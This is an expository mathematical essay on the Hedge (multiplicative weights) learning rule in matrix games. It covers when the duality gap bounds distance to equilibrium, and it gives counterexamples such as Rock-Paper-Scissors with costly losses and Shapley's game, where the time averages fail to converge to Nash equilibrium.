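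Under Hedge, the payoff error can become small long before the average strategy is close to equilibrium. Suppose two rows differ in payoff by $d$. From a uniform start with a constant learning rate $\eta$, the log-ratio of the better row's probability to the worse one's grows by $\eta d$ per round. Once $T$ is well above $1/(\eta d)$, the average strategy plays the worse row with probability about $(\ln 2)/(\eta d T)$. The payoff error is $d$ times this, or $(\ln 2)/(\eta T)$, so a smaller $d$ increases the strategy error without changing the payoff error. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $d = 0.001$, the average after 10,000 rounds has a payoff error of only 0.0004 but still plays the worse row 38% of the time. That share takes about 690,000 rounds to fall to 1%.

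Strategies close to equilibrium, however, always have a small gap. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two strategies' probabilities. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the sum of the two players' total variation distances from an equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that this sum is at most the square root of the relative entropy from equilibrium.

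### A bound that depends on the game

In any fixed matrix game, the distance to equilibrium is at most a constant times the gap, because linear inequalities define the equilibrium strategies. A row strategy $x$ is an equilibrium strategy exactly when $(A^\top x)_j \ge v$ for every column $j$. If $x$ violates any of these inequalities, the largest violation is $v - \min_j (A^\top x)_j$, the amount by which the row player's guarantee falls short of the value.

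Hoffman (1952) proved in *On Approximate Solutions of Systems of Linear Inequalities* that for any solvable system of linear inequalities there is a constant $c$ such that every point violating the inequalities by at most $r$ lies within $cr$ of a solution. The proof uses the inequalities that hold with equality at the solution nearest the point. For each possible set of such inequalities, the ratio of violation to distance has a positive minimum. There are finitely many sets, so one constant works for all of them.

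Applying the theorem to each player and adding the two shortfalls, which sum to the gap, gives

$$\mathrm{dist}(\bar x, X^*) + \mathrm{dist}(\bar y, Y^*) \;\le\; \kappa\,\mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y),$$

where $X^*$ and $Y^*$ are the two players' sets of equilibrium strategies and $\kappa$ depends only on the payoff table. Hoffman pointed out that the theorem is useful even to someone who doesn't know the constant, and gave fictitious play as the example: its computed strategies must approach the set of optimal ones.

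Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010), in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*, derived an exact formula for the smallest $\kappa$ when distance is Euclidean. The gap is a convex function made of flat pieces, and this $\kappa$ is one over its gentlest slope outside the equilibrium set. They warn that evaluating such a measure can be as hard as solving the original problem. Peña, Vera and Zuluaga (2019), in *New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints*, likewise call computing Hoffman's constant "notoriously difficult".

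The flat pieces matter because a function with a curved bottom may not grow at least linearly with distance from its minimum. For example, $x^4$ is the fourth power of the distance to its minimum, so near the minimum it falls below any positive constant times that distance. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2025) studies games whose strategies are quantum states, which form a curved set. It proves that the gap is at least a constant times some power of the distance, and that the power is 1 if some equilibrium consists of two full-rank states. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that matrix games satisfy a linear condition of this kind even when they have many equilibria.

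Some algorithms use the bound to reach high accuracy quickly. Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm (2012), in *First-order algorithm with O(ln(1/ε)) convergence for ε-equilibrium in two-person zero-sum games*, run a smoothing method of Nesterov's and lower the target gap each time the method reaches it. A pair with a small gap is also close to equilibrium, so each stage starts closer than the last and takes no longer. The number of steps then grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, times a factor that depends on the game. The bounds for Hedge's averages don't improve like this, because their start-up term $L/(\eta T)$ doesn't depend on how good the current average is.

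### From log-ratios to strategies

For a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, the pairwise log-ratio identity gives the strategy error exactly. Take the last row and the last column as references, and define

$$B_{ij} = A_{ij} - A_{in} - A_{mj} + A_{mn} \qquad (i<m,\; j<n).$$

This matrix records how the payoff advantage of row $i$ over row $m$ changes when the column player moves probability from column $n$ to column $j$. At equilibrium all rows earn the same, so any difference in their payoffs against $\bar y_T$ comes from the error $\bar y_T - y^*$. Let $\ell_i$ be the change in the log-ratio of row $i$ to row $m$ since round 1. Then $\ell = S_T\,B\,(\bar y_T - y^*)$, leaving out the last entry of the error. Uniqueness makes $B$ square and invertible, so

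$$\bar y_T - y^* = \frac{1}{S_T}\,B^{-1}\ell .$$

The same argument gives the row player's error from the column player's log-ratios, with $-B^\top$ in place of $B$. If $B$ is nearly singular, its inverse turns modest log-ratios into large strategy errors.

Matching Pennies with small stakes is the simplest case. If a match pays $d$ and a mismatch pays 0, then $B = 2d$, and the gap is exactly $d$ times the sum of the two players' distances from half and half. Scaling the payoffs by $d$ has the same effect on Hedge as scaling the learning rate by $d$, so when $d$ is small the players circle the equilibrium very slowly. The table uses $d = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.1$ and the same start as before, 0.7 and 0.4. I computed the later rows from the continuous-time approximation, which is accurate at this small effective rate.

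| Rounds | Averages' total distance from half and half | Gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.0031 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

The gap is small from the first round, because no pair of strategies in this game has a gap above 0.01. The general bound for Hedge adds no information here, because its overreaction term $\eta/4$ is 0.025, which is larger than 0.01. The strategies take about 13,000 rounds to complete one circuit, and the deviations can't cancel much before then.

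From this start, the total distance is at most about $1.3/(\eta d T)$, so it falls below any fixed level after on the order of $1/(\eta d)$ rounds. Reaching a distance as small as $\eta d$ takes on the order of $1/(\eta d)^2$ rounds, which is a million in this example. By then the outward spiral is noticeable and the distance shrinks more slowly, eventually like the long-run estimate, $1/\sqrt{2T}$.

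Players who know that all the stakes are small can raise the learning rate to about $1/d$, and the rates that adapt to the size of the payoffs do this automatically. Neither remedy works when a game mixes large and small stakes. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2024) gives a 3-by-3 example in which only matching actions pay, and the three matches pay $\gamma$, $2\gamma$ and 1. Both players' equilibrium strategies are proportional to $(2, 1, 2\gamma)$. If the row player always plays the third action and the column player always plays the first, the gap is only $\gamma$. Yet for $\gamma = 0.001$, the row player's equilibrium strategy plays the third action less than 0.1% of the time. $\kappa$ grows without bound as $\gamma$ shrinks.

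### What makes a game ill-conditioned

Anagnostides and Sandholm also relate $\kappa$ to features of the game that have a direct meaning. For a game with a unique equilibrium and no ties among its defining inequalities, their result implies that, up to constant factors,

$$\kappa \;\lesssim\; \frac{k^3}{\alpha^2\,\beta\,g},$$

where $k$ is the smaller of the two numbers of actions. The smallest positive probability in the equilibrium is $\alpha$. The margin $\beta$ is the least that a player would lose by switching to an action the equilibrium leaves out. The last quantity, $g$, measures how far the matrix $B$, restricted to the actions in use, is from being singular.

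In the opening example $\beta = d$ is the small quantity, and in low-stakes Matching Pennies it is $g$. A game from Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, shows the effect of a small $\alpha$. With the players' roles swapped so that the row player is the one who maximises, it is

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | $1/2+\delta$ | 0 |
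| Down | 1/2 | 1 |

For $\delta = 0.01$, the column player's equilibrium strategy is Left with probability 0.99, and the row player's is Up with probability 0.495. If the players instead always choose Down and Left, the column player can't do better, and the row player could gain only 0.01 by switching to Up. The gap is therefore 0.01, but the row player's strategy is about half the maximum distance from equilibrium. Up and Down give the row player almost the same payoff against Left, and the column player needs to choose Right only rarely to keep the row player from always choosing Up.

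Here $B = 1 + \delta$, so inverting it is safe, but the log-ratios can grow very large when an equilibrium probability is tiny. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that in the games where optimistic Hedge stays far from equilibrium in relative entropy for a long time, it also stays far in total variation.

Cai and colleagues call a convergence rate "uniform" if its constants are the same for every game of a given size, and "universal" if they may depend on the game. Hedge's bound on the gap of the averages is uniform, while any bound obtained through $\kappa$ on their distance from equilibrium is only universal.

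Such games may be rare in practice. Anagnostides and Sandholm add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of an arbitrary payoff table. With high probability, the distance to equilibrium of every pair of strategies with a gap of $\varepsilon$ in the resulting game is at most $\varepsilon$ times a polynomial in $m$, $n$ and $1/\sigma$. They prove a similar polynomial bound for games in which the equilibrium uses the same set of actions after any change to the table smaller than some fixed size. But a payoff table designed with deliberate near-ties has no such random noise, so the first result does not cover it.

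### Which actions does the equilibrium use?

For actions that the equilibrium leaves out, the gap alone gives a bound. Let $\beta_i = v - (Ay^*)_i$ be the amount by which row $i$ falls short of the value against $y^*$. The average strategy earns $v - \sum_i \beta_i \bar x_{T,i}$ against $y^*$, and it earns at least $v - \mathrm{gap}$ against any opponent. Therefore

$$\sum_i \beta_i\,\bar x_{T,i} \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T).$$

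If the gap is 0.01, an action with a margin of 0.1 has an average probability of at most 10%, but an action with a margin of 0.01 could have any average probability.

Hedge's log-ratios distinguish used from unused actions more sharply than the averages do. If the equilibrium is unique, the log-ratio of an unused row to a used one, divided by $S_T$, tends to minus the unused row's margin. For two used rows, the same quotient tends to zero. However, this distinction is reliable only once $\bar y_T$ is so close to $y^*$ that the remaining payoff errors are well below the smallest margin. Using the gap to guarantee this again requires knowing $\kappa$.

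Finding which actions the equilibrium uses turns an approximate solution into an exact one. For the unique equilibria considered here, the probabilities solve a system of linear equations that make all the actions the opponent uses equally good for the opponent. To check a guess about the used actions, one can solve the equations and compute the gap of the result, which is zero only at an equilibrium. In Anagnostides and Sandholm's analysis, $\beta$ governs how hard it is to find the actions, and $g$ how hard it is to solve the equations.

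### When the gap is enough

A player who only wants protection against an opponent doesn't need to know how far the average is from the nearest equilibrium strategy, because the guarantee of $v - \mathrm{gap}$ holds at any distance.

The gap is also enough to estimate the value of the game. The value lies between the two players' guarantees, so the midpoint between them is off by at most half the gap. In the low-stakes Matching Pennies game, the value is 0.005, and the starting strategies already place it between 0.003 and 0.006.

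Predicting how an equilibrium player would behave, or reporting which actions matter in a game, requires accurate strategies and an accurate payoff table. If every entry in the table may be wrong by up to $e$, the gap of any pair of strategies changes by at most $2e$, but the equilibrium strategies can change completely. In the opening example with $d = 0.001$, errors of 0.002 can reverse the order of the two rows. Solving the mistaken table exactly would then give the wrong row, which earns 0.001 less per round.

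## What do the averages do in games that are not zero-sum?

In a general two-player game, one player's gain need not be the other's loss, so each player has a separate payoff table. Let $A$ hold the row player's payoffs and $B$ the column player's, so that both players now want large entries. Entries lie between 0 and 1 unless an example gives others. Both players still use Hedge, each with their own table. The regret bound and the pairwise log-ratio identity still hold, because each concerns one player facing an arbitrary opponent. The zero-sum argument fails when we add the two regrets, because the players' payoffs no longer cancel.

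### What low regret still guarantees

Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions, row $i$ and column $j$ with probability $\pi_{ij}$, and tells each player which action to take. Before hearing anything, each player may opt out and commit to one fixed action instead. The distribution $\pi$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by opting out:

$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}A_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_k \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}A_{kj}, \qquad\quad \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}B_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_l \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}B_{il}.$$

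A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two actions are independent.

Now average the joint play instead of each player's strategy, giving the pair $(i,j)$ the probability

$$\bar\pi_{T,ij} = \frac{1}{S_T}\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t\, x_{t,i}\,y_{t,j}.$$

$\bar\pi_T$ violates the row player's inequality by $R^x_T/S_T$, the row player's average regret, and likewise for the column player. With 10 actions each and a tuned constant rate, after 10,000 rounds neither player could gain more than 0.011 by opting out. In a zero-sum game, if $\pi$ satisfies both inequalities, then $\max_i(A\bar y)_i \le \min_j(A^\top\bar x)_j$, where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the marginals of $\pi$ for the row and column players. The gap is then zero, so the marginals form a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the two inequalities do not guarantee this.

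In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players can use strictly dominated actions in every round, meaning that another action would earn more whatever the opponent does. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they show the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise, and each may also throw away 0.1 in any round. Throwing money away is strictly dominated. But if both alternate between heads and tails in step and throw away 0.1 every time, each earns 0.9 per round, while any fixed action earns at most 0.5, so neither has any regret. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that this can happen even in well-behaved classes such as congestion games, where players share resources that get slower with use. They construct learning rules whose regret vanishes at the fast rate $1/T$ although every player plays a strictly dominated action in every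 round.

Those rules are chosen for the purpose, and Hedge doesn't behave this way. By the pairwise identity, the log-ratio of "heads, and throw away 0.1" to plain "heads" falls by $0.1\,S_T$, so the probability of the wasteful action shrinks exponentially in $S_T$. Hedge's regret is also never negative, whereas the players in the coin example have an average regret of $-0.4$. Hofbauer and Imhof give the corresponding result for the replicator dynamic, that in the long run at least one fixed action would have earned exactly as much as the player did.

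### The error of the separate averages

To see what happens to $\bar x_T$ and $\bar y_T$ on their own, add up what each player could gain by best-responding to the other's average. Call this sum $G$. In a zero-sum game it is the duality gap. In general,

$$G \;=\; \frac{R^x_T + R^y_T}{S_T} \;+\; \frac{1}{S_T}\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t\,(x_t-\bar x_T)^\top (A+B)\,(y_t - \bar y_T).$$

The second term is a covariance. It measures how much more the two players earned in total, because their strategies varied together, than they would earn by playing their averages independently. Low regret controls only the first term.

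The covariance vanishes when every entry of $A+B$ is the same, as in a zero-sum game, or when each entry is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. If the entries of $A+B$ differ by at most $d$, the covariance is at most $d$, so an almost zero-sum game has almost the usual guarantee. If $A + cB$ is constant for some positive $c$, as when the players of a zero-sum game measure payoffs in different currencies, weighting the column player's gain by $c$ restores the cancellation. Skoulakis and colleagues prove that, under a condition of this kind for networks of players, the time averages of the replicator dynamic converge to equilibrium.

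### When the log-ratios stay small

The pairwise identity gives a second route to equilibrium that doesn't use regret. If no log-ratio of either player has changed by more than $K$, neither player can gain more than $K/S_T$ by deviating from the averages. So if the log-ratios grow more slowly than $S_T$, all of a player's actions earn the same in the limit, and every limit of the averages is a Nash equilibrium. This holds in every two-player game. For example, if both players start from uniform and no probability ever falls below one in a million, $K$ is at most 13.8, and at $S_T = 1000$ neither player can gain more than 0.014.

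Schuster and colleagues' 1981 result on animal contests is the continuous-time version, for play that keeps every type's share above a fixed positive level. Hofbauer and Imhof require only a sequence of times at which the logarithms of the shares are small compared with the elapsed time, and they consider the averages at those times.

The individual rounds matter little in a game where two drivers each choose one of two roads. A driver alone on the first road earns 0.7, a driver alone on the second earns 0.3, and both earn nothing if they choose the same road. If both start from the uniform strategy with the same constant learning rate $\eta$, they always use the same probability $x_t$ for the first road. The log-ratio of the first road's probability to the second's changes by $\eta(0.7 - x_t)$ in round $t$. The only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy is $x = 0.7$.

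When $x_t$ is above 0.7 the log-ratio falls by at most $0.3\eta$, and when it is below 0.7 the log-ratio rises by at most $0.7\eta$. At $\eta = 20$ it therefore stays within an interval of length $\eta$. Summing the updates gives

$$\left|\bar x_T - 0.7\right| = \frac{|\text{change in log-ratio}|}{\eta T} \;\le\; \frac1T .$$

At learning rates below about 9.5, the strategies settle near 0.7, but at $\eta = 20$ there is a three-round cycle in which the probability of choosing the first road is about 0.129, then almost 1, then 0.971. These probabilities average 0.7, as they must. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle, which is one standard definition of chaos. On every one of these paths that stays in the interval, the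 average is within $1/T$ of equilibrium.

Over the three-round cycle, each driver earns about 0.047 per round, against 0.21 at equilibrium, because they keep crowding onto the same road. Their average regrets are 0.163 each, which sum to 0.326, and the covariance is $-0.326$, so the two terms of $G$ cancel. Low regret is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for the averages to be an equilibrium.

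Outcomes can be worse with more players. If all drivers switch together between two identical roads whose delay grows as the $p$-th power of the traffic, the average traffic on each road matches the equilibrium, but drivers wait $2^p$ times as long as under an even split. Piliouras and colleagues prove that projected gradient descent and related rules produce chaos in road games with very many drivers when the learning rates are not scaled down to match the largest possible delay. They find the same factor of $2^p$ in the time-averaged delay.

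The joint record of play can also be far from independent even when the averages exactly match the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Imhof analyze a population of two types, each earning 1 when it meets the other type and 0 when it meets its own, with random shocks to each type's growth. Each type's share averages one half, which is the equilibrium. If the shocks have variance 1, only a third of all meetings are between different types, compared with half if types were drawn independently according to their average shares.

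With three or more players, the pairwise identity usually fails because a payoff depends on products of the opponents' probabilities, and the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. The identity still holds if every pair plays a separate two-player game and each player's payoffs are added together. Piliouras and colleagues use such a game with six players and two actions each. When three of the players exactly mirror the other three, the replicator dynamic is chaotic, yet every player's time average converges to a fully mixed equilibrium. The joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a stricter notion in which players may also reconsider after hearing the mediator's advice. The chaos depends on exact mirroring, because a tiny asymmetry grows until play ends in one of several simpler cycles on the boundary.

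If the averages converge in a two-player game, and $S_T$ grows without limit, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, however large the log-ratios become. The argument that Hofbauer and Imhof used for noisy populations carries over directly to Hedge. In this setting, then, the averages can fail to reach an equilibrium only by failing to converge.

### Rock, Paper, Scissors with costly losses

In the following game, each player's payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and $-b$ for a loss, where $b > 1$. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoff matrix is its transpose.

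| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | $-b$ | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | $-b$ |
| Scissors | $-b$ | 1 | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is still for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. Suppose both players start from the same non-uniform strategy and use the same learning rates. Their strategies then stay identical, so one sequence $x_t$ describes them both.

Let $P_t$ be the product of the three probabilities in round $t$. It is largest, at $1/27$, when the strategy is uniform. The three actions' payoffs always add up to $1-b$, whatever the opponent does, so adding the logarithms of the three updates gives

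$$\ln P_{t+1} - \ln P_t \;=\; \eta_t(1-b) - 3\ln Z_t .$$

By Jensen's inequality, $\ln Z_t$ is at least $\eta_t$ times the expected payoff, and the expected payoff of $x_t$ against itself is $-\tfrac12(b-1)(1-\|x_t\|^2)$, where $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of squared probabilities. Writing $u$ for the uniform strategy, we get

$$\ln P_{t+1} - \ln P_t \;\le\; -\tfrac32\,(b-1)\,\eta_t\,\|x_t-u\|^2 .$$

So the product $P_t$ never rises. Since it started below $1/27$, $x_t$ stays at least some fixed distance from uniform. Each round therefore lowers $\ln P_t$ by at least $c\eta_t$ for some constant $c > 0$, and after $T$ rounds the product has shrunk by a factor of at least $e^{cS_T}$.

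The bound on the product of the probabilities is incompatible with an average near equilibrium. All three actions earn the same against the uniform strategy, so if $\bar x_T$ were close to uniform, the pairwise identity would make the log-ratios small compared with $S_T$. The largest probability is always at least 1/3, so the other two, and therefore the product, could not be as small as the bound requires. Hence no limit point of the average is an equilibrium, for any sequence of rates whose sum is infinite, including decreasing ones.

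In the long run, both players play almost only one action at a time, then move together to the action that beats it. While both play Rock, Paper gains 1 per unit of weight on Rock, and Scissors loses $b$. Suppose that when Rock begins its run, Paper trails by $D$. The run lasts until Paper catches up, which takes a total weight of $D$, and by then Scissors trails by $bD$. Each run is therefore $b$ times as long as the one before.

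With $b = 2$, the latest run has half of the total weight so far, the one before it a quarter, and so on. At the end of a run, the average puts 4/7 on the latest action, 2/7 on the previous one and 1/7 on the third. The average then moves toward the next action, and keeps circling a triangle whose corners are the three versions of this strategy, one for each latest action. Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, gives the same corners for the replicator dynamic and credits the convergence proof to Zeeman and to Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, who named the triangle the Shapley triangle.

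At a corner, a player who uses the average strategy against itself earns $-2/7$, and the best reply earns 0. Each player could therefore gain about 0.286 by switching to the best reply, on payoffs that range from $-2$ to 1. The possible gain reaches about 0.32 along the sides of the triangle, so it never falls towards zero. The actual players tie in nearly every round and earn about 0, which is better than the equilibrium payoff of $-1/3$. Averaging removes what the players gained by moving in step, which is the covariance in the formula for $G$.

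For $b$ slightly above 1, the triangle is small and each player gains about $(b-1)/3$, or 0.003 at $b = 1.01$. At $b = 1$, the ordinary zero-sum game, the triangle shrinks to the equilibrium point.

The weight that the averages put on the equilibrium's actions can also tend to zero. Viossat joins two games of this kind into a 6-by-6 game whose only equilibrium mixes actions 1, 2 and 3 equally. Against that equilibrium, action 4 earns $-5/3$, which is 1 less than actions 1, 2 and 3 each earn. But play that cycles among the first three actions approaches their Shapley triangle, and at the corner $(1, 3, 9)/13$ action 4 earns $11/13$ while the best of the first three earns 0. Play then switches to action 4, enters a second cycle among actions 4, 5 and 6, and never returns to the first three.

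Viossat proves this for almost every starting point of the best-reply dynamic, in which the population moves steadily toward its current best response. The result also holds for every symmetric game with nearly the same payoffs. The same thing happens under the replicator dynamic in a 7-by-7 game. When Hedge uses a constant learning rate, its averages follow the best-reply dynamic more and more closely on a logarithmic time scale, so there is no reason to expect them to avoid this outcome.

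### Shapley's game

This failure was known before Hedge was introduced. In the 1960s, Lloyd Shapley constructed a game in which fictitious play never converges. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Again, the only equilibrium is uniform for both players, and each then earns 1. In *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria* (2010), Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues prove that the averages of multiplicative weights fail to converge in this game unless the players' starting strategies are matched in a special way. Their proof follows the ratio of the two players' probabilities for each action, $x_{t,i}/y_{t,i}$, and uses the logarithm of the largest ratio minus the logarithm of the smallest.

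With equal rates, if action 1 has the largest ratio and action 2 the smallest, this difference grows by at least $3\eta(x_{t,1}-y_{t,1})$, which is positive because the row player uses the action with the largest ratio more than the column player does. The other cases work the same way, so the difference grows in every round and without limit. Eventually the players jump between nearly pure strategies, staying at each one longer than at the one before.

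Following the totals through one cycle shows that each stretch is about two and a half times as long as the one before. The players visit only the six cells off the diagonal, where the two payoffs add up to 3, compared with 2 at equilibrium. This is enough to keep the averages away from uniform, because Hedge never outperforms the best fixed action. The two best fixed actions must therefore together earn at least what the players did, which is close to 3, and against uniform averages they would earn only 2. At the end of each stretch, the two players could together gain about 0.39 by best-responding to each other's averages.

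The exception is when both players start from the same strategy with the same moderate rate. The ratios are then all 1 and stay there, and Daskalakis and colleagues show that the strategies themselves converge to equilibrium exponentially fast. But in Rock, Paper, Scissors with a heavy penalty for losing, identical starts produced the failure, so we can learn little about a game by simulating it from one convenient start. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that the averages fail when players see only each other's sampled actions, or only their own payoffs.

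### A theorem that claims too much

The convergence theorem mentioned in the section on changing learning rates is false as stated. It is supposed to cover every symmetric two-player game, zero-sum or not. According to the theorem, if both players start alike and use rates whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum, such as $1/t$, then every limit of Hedge's weighted averages is an equilibrium. Rock, Paper, Scissors with costly losses is a counterexample. The game is symmetric, adding a constant to make its payoffs positive doesn't change the updates, and the argument above works for any rates with an infinite sum.

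The proof goes wrong where it tries to show that an action whose probability comes arbitrarily close to zero must also vanish from the average. It restarts the clock in some round $k$ and uses the one-sided inequality

$$x_{T+1,i} \;\le\; x_{k,i}\,\exp\Big(\sum_{t=k}^{T}\eta_t\big((Cx_t)_i - x_t^\top C x_t\big)\Big),$$

where $C$ is the payoff table. If the sum in the exponent had the same upper limit for every $k$, one could choose a round in which $x_{k,i}$ is tiny, and the probability would remain tiny for good. The proof assumes such a common limit.

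But the regret bound gives a limit of $\ln(1/x_{k,i})$ plus a constant, which grows as $x_{k,i}$ shrinks. Substituting this limit into the inequality cancels the factor $x_{k,i}$ and leaves only a constant upper bound on the probability. In the game with $b = 2$, every action's probability gets arbitrarily close to zero, yet every action's share of the average rises back to 4/7 in each cycle.

For zero-sum games the conclusion is correct, since it follows from the general bound on the gap. Avramopoulos and Vasiloglou (2023) describe the result for diminishing rates as one about symmetric zero-sum games, and they call it an open question whether Hedge's average can diverge in a symmetric game that is not zero-sum. It can, since the average in the game above can keep circling forever.

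Their evidence was a 6-by-6 symmetric version of Shapley's game with a learning rate of 10. The average moved away from equilibrium when they computed the exponentials in the ordinary way, and converged when an optimisation solver performed each update. They attributed the first outcome to numerical error. One start at one very large rate isn't enough to settle the question, and a solver that stops at a fixed tolerance may also be inaccurate for tiny probabilities, which determine when play moves to the next action.

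### Why no simple rule is likely to work everywhere

Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any learning rule, or any way of averaging its play, can quickly find a Nash equilibrium in every game. Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium uses a fixed-point theorem and doesn't give a way to find one. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD to capture problems like this, where a solution must exist but may be hard to find.

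The model problem concerns a directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The graph may have $2^{100}$ nodes, and a short program computes the neighbours of any given node. One end of a path is known, and the task is to find another end. There must be one, because every path has two ends. Following the path leads to it, but the path may be too long to follow in practice, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

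Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that computing an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD for games with several players, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved it for two players. A fast algorithm for two-player equilibria would therefore also give a fast way to find Brouwer fixed points, and most researchers believe that none exists. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classical method for two-player games, follows a path to an equilibrium, and Savani and von Stengel found games in which that path is exponentially long. The hardness result does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, which linear programming solves efficiently. Symmetric games are no easier, since a standard construction turns any two-player game into a symmetric one.

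Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the computation easier only up to a point. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta used sampling to show that a game with $n$ actions per player has an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes uniformly over a list of on the order of $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ actions, with repeats allowed. For fixed $\varepsilon$, searching all combinations of such lists takes about $n^{\ln n}$ steps, up to a constant in the exponent. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time.

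Hedge needs on the order of $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, each taking little computation, for its averages to come within $\varepsilon$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium in any game, or of a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game. If the averages of any easily computed rule had a similar polynomial bound for Nash equilibria in all two-player games, every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time. However, hardness doesn't rule out averages that converge with no bound on the time, so only a counterexample could refute the theorem in the previous subsection.

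Multiplicative weights have also figured in an attempt to show that the collapse does happen. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD*, argued that every symmetric two-player game either has an equalizer, a strategy against which all actions earn the same, or has an action that some mixture of the others weakly dominates. Linear programming can find either one quickly. An algorithm could then delete dominated actions until an equalizer appeared, and this would solve every game. Avramopoulos later withdrew the claim. A 3-by-3 game shows why it can't be right:

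| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each action is the unique best reply to some column, so none is even weakly dominated. No equalizer exists, because it would have to give actions 2 and 3 an expected payoff of 2 each, which requires probability 2/3 on column 1 and another 2/3 on column 2. The game does have a symmetric equilibrium, $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$, in which action 3 earns 1 and the other two earn 2. Finding it requires knowing to leave out action 3, which cannot be learned by checking for dominated actions. In a large game, there are exponentially many sets of actions that could be the right ones to keep.
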